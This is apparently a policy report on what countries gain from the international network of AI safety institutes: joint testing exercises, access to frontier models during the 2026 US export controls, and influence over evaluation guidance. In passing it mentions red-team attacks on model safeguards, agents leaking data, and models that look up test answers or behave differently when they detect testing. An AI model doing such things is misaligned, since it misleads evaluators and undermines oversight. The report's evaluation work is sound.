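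Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. They argue that contributing tasks and languages is different from being able to run an evaluation, and that more resources on the same terms would not close the gap. That may be too pessimistic for the multilingual exercise, since the prompts, the software and both models are public. A Kenyan team with enough computing power could repeat it without asking anyone, but nothing in the published record suggests that the exercises provided any computing power.

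South Korea is the most convincing case of growing skill. In the second exercise, the staff of its new institute translated and graded. In the third, they also ran their own experiments on several models and found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception they could not explain. Singapore and South Korea then published a joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The two institutes designed 12 everyday office and customer service tasks, and each built its own system for running them. None of the three agents they tested handled every task both correctly and safely.

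The new study also fixed some of the third exercise's problems. It scored safety and competence separately and tracked how often an agent failed before it had any chance to leak something. Instead of giving a general pass or fail, the judge answered 5 to 15 specific questions for each task, such as whether an email contained a password. Baek and colleagues write that the study grew out of the joint exercise and gave both institutes a way to share expertise. All four of the study's Korean authors had worked on the two earlier exercises.

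Still, a new institute in a country with a strong technology industry would have improved quickly anyway. The most demanding work was a project between two institutes, which they could have done under a bilateral agreement. The Network's contribution may have been to bring them together and give them a problem to work on.

**Singapore** has led a strand in every exercise, which probably teaches more than any other role. It also runs cross-border tests outside the Network. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a Singaporean challenge in which testers from nine countries tried to bypass models' safeguards in ten Asia-Pacific languages, and succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English. Singapore has clearly brought a good deal of skill to the Network, but I can't tell how much it has gained there, apart from native speakers to grade responses in languages its own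 staff may not know.

### Attracting staff

Membership might also help an institute recruit. In late 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian policy and research charity, polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about Australia's newly announced institute. *Survey: Experts excited by Australian AI Safety Institute opportunities* (Cyber Daily, 2026) reports that 67.9% said strong international connections would help attract them or people like them to a job there, a higher share than for any other attraction. Some respondents must have skipped the question, because no whole number out of 139 rounds to 67.9%.

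The respondents are the sort of people the institute would want to hire, but they were not a random sample even of their own field, and people who like the idea of the institute may have been more likely to answer. They were also talking about a hypothetical job. The question was about international connections in general, which an institute can also get through bilateral agreements.

Conditions at home seemed to matter more, and membership in the Network would not make up for poor ones. Ninety per cent of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker, and more than half said the same of funding below $10 million a year.

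### Has anyone become better at testing?

Nobody seems to have measured an institute's skill before and after an exercise. The second exercise came closest, because Japan and Australia reran the tests themselves, much as ordinary laboratories check their competence by measuring the same sample and comparing results. But the reruns were meant to show whether a different computing set-up affected the scores. Nobody used them to grade the institutes or repeated them later to look for improvement.

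Without such a measure, the best indication is what each member did. The table lists the main role that Adan and colleagues found on record for each member after the pilot.

| Member | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led a strand | Led a strand |
| United Kingdom | Led a strand | Led a strand |
| Japan | Co-led a strand | Translated and graded |
| Australia | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
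| France | Supplied a benchmark, graded | Ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Translated and graded | Ran its own tests |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the analysis | Ran its own tests |
| Kenya | Graded | Wrote new tasks, graded |
| Canada | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| United States | Commented on the analysis | Absent |

The less experienced institutes led none of the work. Only four members ever led, and three of those were the first countries to set up institutes. Three of the others, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office, went from having no recorded model runs in the second exercise to running their own tests in the third. Japan went from co-leader to grader, though its staff had probably not become less capable. Canada never ran a model, although it has plenty of AI researchers. Roles in an exercise reflect what members agreed to do as well as what they were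 able to do. Adan and colleagues also point out that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Dividing the work saves a network money but may also limit what its weaker members learn. The cheapest arrangement is for Singapore to run every test on a system it already has and for the others to grade the answers. But then Singapore gets most of the practice in setting up models, finding faults and deciding what to measure, while the others learn mainly about grading. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Exercises run this way would cost more and probably go wrong more often, at least at first.

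The arrangement may also have affected the quality of the tests. In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, so Canada and Singapore handled the two Indian languages. In the second exercise, a single native speaker in Canada graded all the Telugu answers. India got some free information about its languages from these exercises, but had no chance to train its own testers or correct the method.

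A country thinking of joining to gain practice should also ask when the next exercise will take place. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no exercises published since July 2025.

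## Access to frontier models and to warnings about them

Most of the strongest models, unlike the open-weight models named in the joint testing exercises, stay on their developers' own computers, so outsiders can test them before release only if the developers agree. Since June 2026, outsiders may also need the US government's approval.

Some countries may hope that joining the Network will bring them closer to frontier models. People tend to use the word "access" for several different benefits, such as testing a model before release, seeing another institute's results, or hearing early about a danger or a change of policy.

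### Testing, results and warnings

Pre-release access is the hardest of these to get. If a country's testers find a way round a model's safeguards before release, the developer still has time to fix it. If they find that the model is good at hacking, the government can tell hospitals and banks to update their software before criminals get hold of the model.

A country can see another institute's test results without computing power or a relationship with the developer. But the other institute chose the tests and may have left out the languages or risks that matter most to that country.

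Warnings can be technical or political. A government might want to know that a new model can find flaws in banking software, or that another government is about to cut off foreign users.

| What a country hopes for | Who decides | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| To test a model before release | The developer and, for American models, increasingly the US government | Trade secrets, national security |
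| To see another institute's results | The institute that ran the test | Its agreement with the developer, secret findings |
| To hear early about a danger or policy change | Whoever knows first | Secrecy, or a decision made in a hurry |

The Network doesn't guarantee its members access to frontier models or warnings about them. Members plan to share results only "as appropriate", and most of their institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain's AISI is one of these institutes, and that changing this would take legislation.

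Companies might also withhold information from an institute that passes their secrets to others, unless the law compels them to share it (Thurnherr, 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*).

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a particular secret, independently of the others. If ten institutes know it, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A developer willing to give one government's testers access to a model could therefore reasonably refuse to give access to testers from ten governments.

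Some findings are too dangerous to share, and the rules for access can also be secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that uses a classified threshold to define which models the government wants to preview, so foreign institutes cannot see the criteria.

RUSI also warns against treating pre-release access as a mark of prestige. Tests before release have limits, and developers acknowledge that many of their tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An institute that gets a model on the day of its public release loses the chance to test it early, but can still learn a great deal.

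### A proposal for what to share

Thurnherr, then at King's College London, considered what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the Network. They had the most to share because they worked most closely with the leading developers.

Under the proposal, institutes would share useful information with the whole Network unless it could include a company's secrets or, if leaked, could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. For now, they would hold back information that carries either risk, though they could still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide less clear cases one at a time.

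| Advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, test results once a model is out |
| Withhold from the Network for now | Test results before release, pre-release access itself, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other trade secrets |

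Thurnherr expected sharing to benefit the two institutes as well. If institutes agreed on methods, companies would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Other institutes would trust the two more and could take on some of the research. But sharing takes staff time, and if all institutes adopt the same method, they may all miss its faults.

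The proposal is discouraging for a country deciding whether to join. Much of what would be shared by default is already public, such as AISI's testing software and the Network's best practice guidance. The Network would not get pre-release models or early results, so a country that wants those would have to get them through a close ally or from a developer that trusts it.

The rule also seems too rigid for emergencies. A warning that a model can break into hospital systems is most useful before the model's release, which is when Thurnherr would have the institutes withhold test results from the Network. The institutes could instead share the conclusion without the method. Thurnherr suggests something similar for cyber incidents, where a less detailed report might be safe to share.

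The list also leaves out governments' own plans. In 2026, other members most needed to know what the US Commerce Department was about to do, though in 2025 it had been reasonable to assume that institutes and companies would hold the important information.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

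Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, published on 3 June 2026, counted 12 named partners with access, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. The US government and AISI also had access.

Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

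The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

A developer would want these testers because they had tracked AI hacking since 2023 and had built a test that no earlier model could finish. Once the results were public, though, both members and non-members could read them.

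Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states wanted more than published results. They asked for access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. No European institution could see those findings, according to The Next Web. The EU and Britain both belonged to the Network, but the European Commission still had to ask Anthropic for access.

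The Commission negotiated with two rival developers. In May, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, OpenAI offered it a different model with strong hacking skills, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco that day to request access to the model. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

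ENISA could not start using Anthropic's Mythos model at once because the two sides still had to agree on how to keep it secure, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

The AI Office, not ENISA, represents the EU in the Network. It has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but the Commission could use that power only from August 2026. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it regulates them. The EU therefore got its offer through talks between the Commission and a company, while finance ministers and the central bank pressed for it.

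Japan had one of the world's first three AI safety institutes, but Chatham House named no Japanese body among those with access in early June and described the rest of the world as excluded. Japanese organisations may have been among the 40 unnamed organisations with access, or may have gained access later. Another warning was due to reach governments through the Financial Stability Board, which Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief in May.

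### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which went to a much smaller group, was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI and the US government had both helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch to find weaknesses.

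On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department required a licence for any export of the models and counted remote use as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this novel, because official opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. The licence requirement was also the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude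 Mythos 5*. A foreign institute that had read the existing rules carefully would not have expected it.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought that the flaws it exposed were minor and that other public models could also find them. British testers had helped examine the safeguards, but this gave Britain no say in what happened next.

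The order made no exception for allies or for other members of the Network. On 14 June, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

Britain reportedly asked for special treatment, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Administration officials indicated that any relaxation of the ban would probably apply worldwide.

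French President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit in Evian with other leaders and the heads of AI companies on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Three diplomatic sources gave a similar account in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026).

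Five of the seven G7 countries have their own seats in the Network, and Germany and Italy take part through the EU. Their governments could have raised export policy there, but presidents and prime ministers decided that policy, and testing officials had no power to change it.

The US government relaxed the order on 26 June by letting a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that all of them were American. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) quotes his announcement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

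In return, Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Other countries regained access to the models but received no assurance that it would last.

### The complaint in Seoul

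The Network's members met in Seoul a few days later. Delegates called on the US government to share relevant information with them before taking similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, described the unease to MLex (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls would put countries outside the leading group at a disadvantage.

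This is one official's account, given to one news service. But Kim runs a member institute and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a disagreement at a meeting in his own country's capital.

According to Kim, the delegates wanted to hear about such decisions sooner. This was a modest request, far short of a veto. It suggests that membership had not brought them the warning they wanted, even though the American institute, CAISI, belongs to the department that issued the order. CAISI's staff may not have known about the order either, or may not have been allowed to mention it.

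By then the White House had more say over releases generally. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, the British institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. UK officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

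The British government played down the Mythos decision. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that point, the decision could be read as a one-off.

In the same month, ENISA got access to Mythos 5, five months after the original Mythos announcement. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that Anthropic had granted access after talks with the Commission, as Newman reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). OpenAI moved faster, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

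| Model | Britain's AISI | The EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Published test results that month | Offer in early June |
| Fable 5, June | Tested safeguards before launch | Public model |
| Mythos 5, June | Published findings on its behaviour by September | Access in September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before launch | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested before release | Access about a week after release |

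On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also gave as a reason that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies".

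A US request to test models first can limit other countries' access before launch as much as a ban would, depending on the timetable. The June executive order invited developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners received it. If a developer finishes a model five weeks before launch and American testers take all 30 days, British testers have five days left, or none if the developer finishes it only 30 days before launch.

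Reactions to the loss of Mythos 5.1 were already divided. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Britain could not sensibly build its AI strategy on the institute beyond the next two years. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

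Compulsory testing would give Britain more leverage over companies that want British customers. It would not help much against an order like June's, because an American company cannot hand over a model that its government forbids it to export. The company could only delay or cancel its British launch.

The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without upsetting the administration. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relayed the report but said Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access, and conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

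### What got countries through the door

Membership in the Network did little to help countries get access to frontier models in 2026. Developers had let Britain test models before the Network existed, so its membership cannot explain that access. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after the two negotiated, but the offer was for an agency that does not hold the EU's seat in the Network. On 12 June, nine of the ten members lost access to two models because of an order from the tenth member's government.

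Proven skill looks more useful, though it did not protect Britain in September. AISI can give developers something in return for access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But Britain also has a large budget, an early start and close ties with the United States, so it is unclear from its example how much of its access comes from skill alone. Access also builds skill, which makes it harder for a newer institute to compete with a team that has tested most of the major models since 2023.

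Close ties with Washington did not guarantee access either. Britain had signed a testing agreement with the United States in April 2024, but it still lost access in June along with everyone else. The relationship may have contributed to the October reversal. Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the dispute became public. But neither government seems to have explained the change, and a complaint from the companies could also have caused it.

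A contract with an AI company offers limited protection because Washington can overrule the company. A University of Surrey paper on the June episode advised countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead. That makes sense, since a guarantee needs to come from whoever can cut off access. But a government that invokes national security may not feel bound by its guarantee, and few countries have enough to offer Washington in exchange.

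Bilateral agreements may be more useful for sharing information than for gaining access to models. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on frontier model capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. The two governments will also work on compatible security standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they do not promise each other access to any model.

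Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Britain and Canada both belong to the Network, so their choice of another channel suggests that they do not consider the Network suitable for secrets. Thurnherr's proposal would also lead them to use such channels. New Zealand, which is not in the Network, may therefore be better placed to receive a secret warning than members such as Japan, South Korea and Kenya.

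A supporter of the Network could reply that it at least let members press the point together, since Washington can more easily ignore a call from one institute head than the same complaint from several at a meeting. Chatham House wrote in June that the Network was not designed for political action but still gave its members a platform for coordination. It saw this as a better option for middle powers than siding with a great power, and wanted them to strengthen the Network so that they could share information about threats and support emergency teams across borders. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 also promised wider sharing of findings.

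The complaint has had no visible result so far. The White House asked developers to hold models back from a fellow member about two months after the Seoul meeting, and nobody has publicly linked the October reversal to the Network. Members could still agree on a small step, such as a phone call before a government restricts a model that other institutes are testing. Britain, Canada and France can also take such requests to the G7. Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to neither the G7 nor the Five Eyes, so complaining jointly through the Network is probably more useful to them.

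## Influence over technical standards

The Network's members write documents about how to test AI together, so they have a better chance of changing those than an American export order, which they could not change.

A country has influence over a text if the text would be different without that country's involvement. Suppose Kenya wants the Network to recommend testing every model in at least two languages. Kenyan officials may attend the meeting, and the drafters may consult them, but Kenya has influence only if the recommendation appears in the document and would not have appeared otherwise. Keeping a sentence out also counts as influence, though it leaves no trace in the text.

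The Network does not publish its drafts or say who asked for what. Outsiders can judge members' influence only from the finished documents, mainly by looking at whose work those documents cite or reuse.

### How an agreed practice could become a standard

The Network does not issue technical standards. In its mission statement, published by ISED, the members aim to support "the adoption of interoperable principles and best practices". Standards bodies and regulators are free to ignore these, and the Network's work can become a standard only if another body adopts it.

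One possible venue for influence is SC 42, the joint AI committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes how it works. Each country sends one delegation, usually from its national standards body, and the delegations have equal votes. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. These standards are voluntary but can become binding if a law refers to them. The committee is slow, typically revising a standard only every five years.

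The Network has no vote on SC 42. A member institute could advise its country's delegation or supply an expert for a working group, but few institutes had much to do with the committee in 2024.

Countries can also influence standards through national guidance. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. It is also writing "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up work on formal standards, and one of them is about AI testing. American methods can therefore reach the standards bodies without going through the Network.

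Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI models or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought this chapter might indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

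The code may be the most direct way for the Network's guidance to gain legal force. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office asked experts how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be if they test models under the code, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The Network wrote its July guidance for outside evaluators too, so the AI Office could tell them to follow it. There is no public sign that it has done so. So far the Network has instead drawn on the code. A footnote in its guidance cites the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

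### What the members agreed in February 2026

On 13 February 2026, two months after the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions, which AISI set out in full. The July guidance develops some of the eight points and drops others.

| Agreed in February | In the July guidance |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | Steps for defining what to measure |
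| Be open about methods, so that others can repeat the test | Detailed advice on logs and settings |
| Fit the test to its aim, whether that is best-case or everyday performance | A long section on drawing out a model's ability |
| Check quality, for example by reading transcripts | Trial runs, transcript reviews, a list of common faults |
| Report each evaluation separately | No matching advice |
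| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | No matching advice |
| Make results robust and state how uncertain they are | Advice on validity, sample size and margins of error |
| Consider different languages and cultures | No matching advice |

The guidance probably omits the two points on reporting because it does not extend to interpreting results. The omission of the point on languages is more surprising. Members had made that point partly because of tests of safeguards, which the guidance leaves out, but they had also mentioned performance, which it does cover, and they had two multilingual exercises to draw on. Any official who argued for that point in San Diego had gained little by July.

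Individual members have since taken up most of the open questions.

| Open question | Who took it up |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how the thing they measure could cause harm? | Apparently the EU AI Office |
| What should evaluators prioritise? | France |
| What information should they share? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Nobody in a separate paper |
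| How should they test whole AI systems? | Singapore |

### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is 20 pages long. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It is written for evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover building new ones, attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do before. The members started with automated evaluations because they expect new evaluators to start there too.

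Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They should then survey public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions, and check whether each measures that ability. Members recommend reading some of the questions, looking for a human score to compare with, and avoiding benchmarks on which all strong models already do equally well. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before.

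According to the members, evaluators comparing models should grade them all by the same rules but need not always give them the same prompt. A company that wants to know which of two models works better with its existing prompt should use that prompt for both. A government that wants to know whether either model could help someone attack a power station should find the most effective prompt for each, because a poorly written one would hide what the model can do.

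Capability elicitation means getting the most out of a model, and it takes a lot of trial and error with prompts and settings. Evaluators may adjust the prompt until it suits the same questions they report results on, which the members call one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They recommend splitting the questions into separate sets, with two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and not looking at the last set until tuning is finished.

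This protection has a price. On a benchmark of 200 questions, it leaves about 50 for the final score. If a model gets 80% of those right, the usual 95% margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11*

or 11 percentage points either way. With all 200 questions it would be about 5.5 points. The members add in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb, and that evaluators with a very large set of questions can tune on a smaller share.

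Evaluators should also report their settings, including how much reasoning they allowed the model, whether its safeguards were on and which provider ran it. The provider matters because the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers.

The members recommend saving every input and output, including those of any model that did the grading. The records should also include the model version, the provider, the exact code version and a label for each run, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final result. Evaluators should start with small runs and read the transcripts, especially of failures. They may find that a model looked up the answers online, or that it detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

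An experienced laboratory probably does most of this already. A new testing company gets a usable checklist.

### How much of it comes from NIST

NIST published its own draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's consensus. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three sections: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's guidance has the first two, in the same order and under nearly the same headings, but not the third.

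The members also took their three principles for designing a test from NIST: it should allow comparison, resemble real use and keep costs under control. The members mention NIST AI 800-2 ten times in the main text, mostly to refer readers to it for more detail.

The framework is therefore largely American, but much of the detail on elicitation is British. The advice on splitting the questions follows AISI's protocol, and the members use AISI's term "capability elicitation" rather than NIST's "performance optimisation". The advice on logs draws on a joint British and American paper. The EU also contributed, through an article in *Science* to which the members refer evaluators with few resources. AI Office staff helped to write the article, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

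None of the 27 entries in the bibliography is an official publication from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya or South Korea, or a report on the joint testing exercises, where those countries did most of their documented work. These countries may still have changed the wording in ways that a bibliography would not show.

The Network could also have influenced NIST, which published its draft after hosting the other members in San Diego. But NIST credits the draft to its own research and its work with American AI organisations, and does not mention the Network.

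Non-members could also contribute, as NIST accepted comments from anyone until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on the university's research into the reliability of AI agents. The Network's guidance then recommended a paper on the same subject by a team that includes Princeton's Arvind Narayanan. The comment may not have influenced that recommendation, but the Network's reading list included work by university researchers who were not members and none from six member governments.

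In August 2026 NIST published another draft, on how organisations can design their own evaluations, and took comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The Network has not yet covered that subject, and if its members decide to, the United States will again have a text ready.

### Papers under members' own names

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with the products that companies build on top of models. A model might make up a historical fact, while a customer service chatbot that uses the model might make up a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. Testers should therefore use the product as its customers do, with the same tools and filters, but in a copy that cannot affect live systems. Since there is often no accepted pass mark,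 the institute suggests listing the failures that are never acceptable. For everything else, testers can compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

Canada's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their purpose, method, settings, margin of error and any conflicts of interest. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

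ISED also suggests that evaluators could securely send details of how to break a model's safeguards to trustworthy parties, such as the Network's members. If evaluators around the world did this, membership in the Network would become more valuable, which is one way countries can benefit from writing the advice that others follow.

The French paper is about how to run evaluations when time, computing power and staff are short. As AISI summarises it, evaluators should first ask who will use the result and what finding would change that person's decision. They can then run a light test and investigate further only if it finds something.

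Writing a paper is the easiest way for a member to publish its views, because nine other governments do not have to approve every sentence. For the same reason, the papers are weak evidence of influence. Singapore and Canada could have published much the same advice without belonging to the Network, though it gave them the questions they addressed and probably some readers.

### Have smaller members changed a text?

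Singapore is the clearest case of such influence. The July guidance refers three times to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. One reference follows an example about hiring software, in which employers who mainly want to avoid missing a good candidate need a different measure of success from those who want to filter out weak ones. The *Starter Kit* has the same example, which suggests that the passage came from there. The guidance also recommends Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, alongside Britain's Inspect.

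These additions are modest, mostly illustrations and further reading, but they would probably be missing if Singapore had stayed out. Singapore was also in an unusually strong position for a small country, because it had led part of every joint exercise and had written national guidelines that the drafters could use.

Japan changed a shared method in the third joint exercise, when the organisers took its advice to keep the judge models' verdicts off the main grading sheet. But the members' guidance does not include this change. The members sensibly advise evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement, but do not tell them to hide the judge models' verdicts first, so a new evaluator could repeat the mistake the Japanese team found.

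Kenya changed the content of a test by writing ten fraud tasks for the third exercise. There seems to be no published case of Kenya or South Korea changing the Network's written guidance.

Members have had the most say over the documents they drafted. Australia and Canada, for example, drafted the research agenda on AI-generated content. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office and Britain coordinated the Network's 2024 joint statement on risk assessment.

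### The seat-at-the-table argument

Governments often justify joining international bodies by saying that they need a seat at the table. For the Network, the argument needs five premises:

1. The Network's texts will affect how people test AI, either directly or through standards and laws.
2. The texts could reasonably say different things, and the country cares which.
3. A member can change them more easily than an outsider can.
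4. The country has something to propose and someone who can argue for it.
5. No existing member would make the same proposal anyway.

The first premise is still a prediction, because the guidance is five months old and no standards body or regulator appears to have adopted it.

The network's members left open whether a version of a test that needs less computing power counts as good practice. If they decide that it does not, evaluators in poorer countries may find that nobody trusts their results. That could also affect trade if countries ever accept one another's tests.

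Deciding by consensus supports the third premise, because a single member can hold up a sentence it dislikes. However, blocking the joint text does not affect the national guidance behind it. If Kenya had blocked the July document, evaluators could still have used NIST AI 800-2, over which Kenya has no veto. A veto is least useful against a government that can publish a widely read text by itself.

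Many countries would not meet the fourth premise, at least for now. Whether the fifth holds depends on how unusual a country's needs are. Canada or Australia would probably raise most of the points New Zealand would want to make, but none of the ten members has India's range of languages.

Sceptics can also point to NIST's promise that CAISI would advocate for US interests in the Network. If the strongest member uses the talks to spread its own methods, a small member may do little more than endorse them. That endorsement has some value to the United States, because practices backed by ten governments look more neutral than a draft from the US Commerce Department.

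NIST may only have been frank, since every member presumably promotes its own interests. NIST also said it wanted evaluation methods to reflect "gold-standard measurement science", which other countries want too. The interests of the United States and a small member are more likely to conflict over what to leave out. A text could omit testing in Kiswahili, for example, because none of its drafters included it, even if nobody in Washington opposed it.

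American advocacy also suggests that the Network's texts are worth influencing, which gives countries with capable evaluators a reason to attend and argue for their positions. Given the US statement, countries without such evaluators have good reason to expect to gain little.

### Leicht's objection

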